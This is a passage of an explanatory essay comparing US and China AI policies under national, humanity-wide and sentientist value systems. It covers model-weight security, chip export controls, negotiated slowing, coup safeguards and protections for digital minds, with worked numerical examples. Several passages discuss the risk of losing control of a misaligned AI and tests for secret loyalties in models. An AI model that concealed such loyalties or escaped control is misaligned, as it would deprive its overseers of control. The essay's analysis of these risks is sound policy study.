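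If the view she favours always supports her own country, that is a warning sign. She might appeal to all of humanity when she thinks her country's lead would benefit everyone, and to her duty to her citizens when it would not. Each argument could be reasonable by itself, but someone who was really unsure between the views would expect to sometimes decide against her own country.

This doesn't prove that she is biased, because one country could have the better case many times in a row. A judge who always finds against her own country isn't necessarily fairer, since she may just want to look impartial. She can check for bias better by writing down the credences, the exchange rate and the list of options before calculating any scores, and then swapping the two countries' names. If she would dismiss the same calculation as an excuse when a minister in Beijing made it, she shouldn't use it herself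 to justify a decision in Washington.

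## Which policies change with the value system

A minister who can't choose between the three views can still act on a policy that all three recommend. To look for one, she can separate worries about who builds advanced AI from worries about how they build it, and ask which improvements people with very different values would all want.

### Who builds AI, and how

In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), Holden Karnofsky contrasts a "competition" frame, in which people care most about which governments, companies or people are in charge when AI starts to transform the world, with a "caution" frame, in which they care most about whether development is rushed and whether rivals can cooperate. Someone in the competition frame may want to speed up her own country's laboratories and be tough with its rivals, while someone in the caution frame often thinks that both would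 make things worse.

Either frame is compatible with any of the value systems, since adviser A also fears a misaligned AI and adviser B may think a dictatorship's lead would be bad for people everywhere.

Karnofsky thinks the choice between the frames depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, whoever builds advanced AI first can probably use it as they like, so it matters a lot who they are. If it is very hard, haste endangers everyone. He takes both frames seriously but fears that people will overrate competition, because beating the bad guys is exciting, speeding up AI pays well, and people are too sure they know who the good guys are. These are reasons to distrust enthusiasm for a race, but they aren't evidence about how hard alignment is. Karnofsky also admits that a cautious person might want one country to hurry now so that it can slow down later.

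In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) look for agreement without trying to settle whose values are right. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change what people want from a government, whatever they want now. They call this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change from each starting view, just as a vector field has an arrow at every point.

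Suppose a libertarian rates the importance of economic equality at 2 out of 10 and a socialist rates it at 8. If AI made most people's labour worthless, the libertarian might move to 4 and the socialist to 9. They would still disagree, but both would want more equality than before, and a government could act on that.

Bostrom and colleagues exclude any change that people would not want everyone to make. Advanced AI might give each of two countries a stronger reason to attack the other, but neither would want both to act on it. The advice to "race harder" is also excluded if each country that follows it makes the others less safe. The approach doesn't specify how far a government should go, so people who agree on a direction can still disagree about a particular policy.

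### Policies that all three advisers support

The three advisers are American again, and all of them want companies to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule included an export control on the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration first said it would not enforce the rule, then formally repealed it in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Even under the rule, a thief would not have applied for an export licence, so protection against theft depends mostly on the companies' own security.

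Adviser A doesn't want a rival to steal what her country paid for. Adviser B worries that thieves could strip out a model's safeguards and sell it to anyone. Both also want to keep the time a lead provides. With a seven-month lead, American companies could spend six months testing a model and still be ahead, unless someone copied the weights during the tests. Adviser C shares these concerns and would add that thieves are unlikely to care whether the model can feel.

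People with any of these value systems might stop supporting the protection of model weights from theft if they thought the company holding the weights was more dangerous than the likely thieves. If the company's chief executive were planning a coup, a leak would at least end his monopoly. But it would also make the model available to every other would-be dictator, so courts and inspectors would be a better remedy. Protection is also pointless for models whose makers publish the weights, as several Chinese companies do.

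Safeguards against a small group seizing power could include outside tests for secret loyalties and records showing when one executive uses an unusual amount of computing power. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Trump said he would choose the person to oversee it. It might help stop a chief executive from seizing power, but it offers little protection against a president.

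Trump and Xi reached an agreement on military AI in November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. That guards against an AI that starts a war by itself, but not against a general who orders robots to arrest the legislature, because he is a human making a military decision.

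Adviser A supports safeguards because a clique in Washington would rule her compatriots first. Adviser B objects to such a clique anywhere, and adviser C thinks a very small group is less likely to include anyone who would bargain for animals.

The safeguards might also slow American companies down. Suppose they would prevent any coup but lower the chance of an American lead from 55 to 50 percent. This example ignores the risk of losing control of AI. If adviser A gives 100 points to an American lead under working institutions, 30 to a Chinese lead and 40 to rule by an American clique, she accepts the safeguards if the chance of a coup after an American lead would otherwise be above about 11 percent. Adviser B gives a Chinese lead 90 points and a clique 60, so she accepts them above about 2 percent. Adviser C gives either country 10 points, so she loses nothing if China leads instead and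 accepts the safeguards at any risk of a coup.

### Sharing benefits abroad

The advisers also agree on sharing some of AI's benefits with other countries, though not on how much. China's 2025 plan promises help for developing countries and the United States mostly offers to sell its technology, but neither policy gives people abroad a claim to a share of the benefits. When BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced new chip rules in November, it said the United States was committed to promoting American technology worldwide "for legitimate commercial purposes".

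Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but bears her share of the risk from superintelligence. They argue that fairness requires that she also get a share of the benefits if things go well. This argument should persuade adviser A, because it treats the payment as compensation for a danger that A's own country imposed on foreigners, and even Miller is strict about harming foreigners.

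The compensation might have to be large. In the opening example, speeding up raised the risk of losing control by ten percentage points. If the girl's life is worth 1,000 units to her, she loses 100 units on average. She can collect only if people keep control, and the chance of that is 85 percent, so her share would have to be worth about 118 units. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a rule like this could discourage useful experiments unless someone also counted their benefits to other people.

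A very rich world could be generous with little sacrifice. They calculate that 5 percent of world output could pay everyone $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times as large as it was in 2017. In such a world, they think, a rich state's choice to give something rather than nothing would matter much more than its choice to give 10 percent rather than 0.1 percent. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a tiny positive number.

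Only an extremely partial adviser would refuse to share any of the wealth from AI with other countries. Suppose AI raised the average American income to $1 million while the average elsewhere was $10,000. If each doubling of income does a person the same amount of good, an extra dollar would do 100 times as much good abroad. An adviser who counted a compatriot three times as much as a foreigner would keep sharing until Americans were only three times as rich as foreigners. Adviser B would stop only when incomes were equal, unless sharing that much would shrink total income. Adviser C would want to know what people bought with the money, because people usually eat more meat as they get richer. She might ask for the deal to include protection for farmed animals.

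If AI brought only modest growth, adviser A would have less to spare and might offer little beyond compensation. Both countries also have a selfish reason to agree on sharing early. While nobody knows which country will win, a promise that the winner will share insures both against losing. As one country becomes surer of winning, it has less reason to sign.

### Disputes that are mostly about facts

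People on both sides of the argument over selling chips to China usually say they are putting America first. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would strengthen America's technology industry. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, had argued that keeping American companies out of China could help their Chinese competitors. But Treasury Secretary Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict some Nvidia chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. These men disagree about what selling chips will do, and they could disagree about that even if they all gave Chinese citizens' interests the same weight.

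Actual exports have also differed a good deal from the written policy. From January 2026 the United States considered H200 exports case by case, on conditions that included independent testing and a cap of half the number sold to American customers. In July Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. About 600,000 H200s were meanwhile waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, because Beijing was restricting imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips.

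Checks on the buyers may not work well either. A New York Times investigation found that one approved company's listed address was an empty building, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*.

Washington has tightened control over rented chips at the same time. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in data centres abroad, many in Southeast Asia (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre, anywhere, that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly 760 H200s, converted from the technical unit in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia,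 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but generally exempts companies with headquarters in the United States.

Adviser A supports chip controls if they preserve the American lead. Adviser B may support them too, because they could give American companies time to be careful, but she has to weigh the harm to about 600 million people in those five countries. The exemption should bother her most, because it lets an American company in Malaysia import chips without the licence that a Malaysian company needs. Adviser C cares about the controls only as far as they change the risk of catastrophe or the treatment of animals and digital minds.

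For all three advisers, the decision depends on what the controls do. If the controls push China to develop equally good chips of its own, the United States loses sales and gains no lead. Suppose instead that they raise the American chance of winning the race from 53 to 63 percent but also make war more likely. With the values used in the simulation, adviser A supports the controls unless they add more than about a 12 percent chance of a war as bad as extinction. The limit is about 3 percent for B and 1 percent for C. So in this case the advisers disagree only if the added risk of war is between about 1 and 12 percent.

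The case for negotiated slowing also depends more on facts than the usual arguments suggest. Supporters speak of "pacing the frontier", which was the title of a July 2026 letter and part of the title of Amodei's September essay. Later in September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical except that the White House says "super intelligence" where Beijing says "AI". Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither sets a limit on how fast companies may develop AI.

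The talks had become a little more specific by November. Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could eventually help each side check that the other was keeping to a slower pace, but exchanging methods doesn't require either side to let inspectors in. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

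In the opening example, slowing down carried a 5 percent risk of losing control. Here that risk stays fixed while the risk from speeding up varies, and any increase is subtracted from the home country's chance of leading. Adviser C wants to speed up only if the risk from doing so is below 5 percent, adviser B if it is below 8.5 percent, and adviser A if it is below 29.5 percent. All three therefore recommend speeding up when that risk is below 5 percent and negotiating when it is above 29.5 percent.

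People who study these risks disagree by far more than that. Karnofsky describes an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some put the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5 percent, and others put it above 95 percent. The survey is at least five years old, and it didn't measure how much of the risk came from haste. Still, two people at opposite ends of that range would probably disagree about slowing down even if they had exactly the same values. Their disagreement would be strong evidence about whose good they counted only if both put the risk at the same level, say 15 percent.

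### Policies on which the views split

There is no joint American and Chinese project to build advanced AI, and the September agreement doesn't propose one. On the simulation's figures, such a project is worth attempting for adviser B if it has at least a 12 percent chance of success, and for adviser A if it has at least a 74 percent chance. For adviser C, it is worth attempting even with almost no chance of success. Adviser A would reject even a project that was certain to succeed if her country were likely enough to win. Better forecasts would narrow the advisers' disagreement but might not end it, because adviser A thinks sharing control with China is much worse than an American win.

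The vector field approach does not settle who should hold power. Bostrom and colleagues say the world should be able to take drastic action in time if a failure to cooperate would otherwise lead to catastrophe. They allow for either a joint project or one state with a decisive strategic advantage to make that possible. Adviser A can therefore accept the goal and argue that her own country should have that power.

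A few officials might also capture a joint project, with no rival project left to resist them. Suppose capture would lower the value of the joint project's future from 1 to 0.6 for adviser B, and from 0.7 to 0.2 for adviser A. If the United States had a 53 percent chance of winning a race, adviser B would still prefer a guaranteed joint project to racing unless the chance of capture was above 58 percent, and adviser A would prefer it unless that chance was above 27 percent. Rules that gave several countries a veto over the project's most dangerous uses could therefore win over some supporters of the national view, though they might also slow the project's response in an emergency.

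The advisers disagree most about protection for animals and digital minds. Farmed animals have some legal protection, such as California's ban on selling eggs from tightly caged hens, but the law does much less for digital minds. Anthropic voluntarily lets some models end abusive conversations, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Advisers A and B will accept precautions that burden people very little. Adviser C would impose considerably heavier burdens, because nearly all the beings she counts could be animals or digital minds.

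Economic growth could bring the three closer on farming. Suppose that ending factory farms would cost each person $100 a year, and that a government would give up at most 0.1 percent of people's income for animals. It would close the farms once the average income passed $100,000. A government willing to give up 1 percent would close them at $10,000, and one that didn't care about animals at all would never close them. Bostrom and colleagues make this point without the numbers, and conclude that even a tiny concern for animals could be enough in a very rich world. They add that good meat substitutes might remove the conflict altogether.

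Growth may not help digital minds in the same way, because the cost of protecting them could grow with the economy. If most workers were digital, treating them better would affect nearly every business. Bostrom and colleagues also note that developers create large numbers of AI agents during training, and that nobody would hear an agent suffering inside a chip. Competition between countries makes digital minds harder to protect, since a company could move its digital workers to wherever the rules were weakest. Adviser C therefore needs countries to agree on common rules, and a race makes that less likely.

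Even she would need limits on copying before she gave digital minds the vote. Bostrom and colleagues mention that copies could inherit a share of the original's vote. If someone with one vote made 999 copies of herself, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote, so copying would give her no extra voting power.

Advisers B and C could each reverse their advice on protecting AI systems. Strong evidence that these systems can't feel would lead C to drop the protections for them, but not those for hens. Strong evidence that they can feel would not be enough to persuade B, because she counts only humans, but she would accept protections that were nearly free or made AI safer for people.

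### The seven policies compared

The table gives each adviser's recommendation on the illustrative figures above.

| Policy | Status in early December 2026 | A (national view) | B (humanity-wide view) | C (sentientist view) | What would reverse the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Mostly up to companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | The company is more dangerous than the thieves |
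| Safeguards against a takeover | Voluntary White House accord | Yes, if the coup risk is above 11% | Yes, if it is above 2% | Yes | A low coup risk and a costly loss of lead |
| Sharing benefits abroad | Chinese promises of aid, American sales | Some | As much as is practical | As much as is practical, with protection for animals | Modest growth (for A) |
| Chip export controls | New licences for rented chips, H200 shipments stopped | Yes, if the added war risk is below 12% | Yes, if it is below 3% | Yes, if it is below 1% | No lasting effect on China, or a higher risk of war |
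| Negotiated slowing | Talks and an incident channel, no limits | Only if speeding up has a risk above 29.5% | Only if the risk is above 8.5% | Only if the risk is above 5% | A different estimate of the risk |
| Joint international project | None | Only if an American win is unlikely enough | Yes | Yes | The American chance of winning, or capture by a few officials |
| Protecting animals and digital minds | Some laws for animals, voluntary steps for AI | Only if cheap | Only if cheap | Yes | The cost, or evidence about sentience (for C) |

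### When one policy gets in the way of another

The table lists each policy separately, but a government has to pursue several at once. Tough chip controls may make China less willing to negotiate about slowing down. The US government announced its new rule on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, and the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still used the meeting to call for cooperation on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A single meeting is weak evidence, but it suggests the two governments can discuss AI safety while they disagree about chips.

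Controls could even help the negotiations if the United States offered to relax them in return for inspections. Permission to buy H200s may not matter much to Beijing, which was keeping hundreds of thousands of them out of the mainland. Access to rented chips might matter more, since that is what Beijing protested about. Adviser B could readily accept such an exchange. Adviser A would first want to know how much of her country's lead she was giving up and whether the inspectors would see what China was building.
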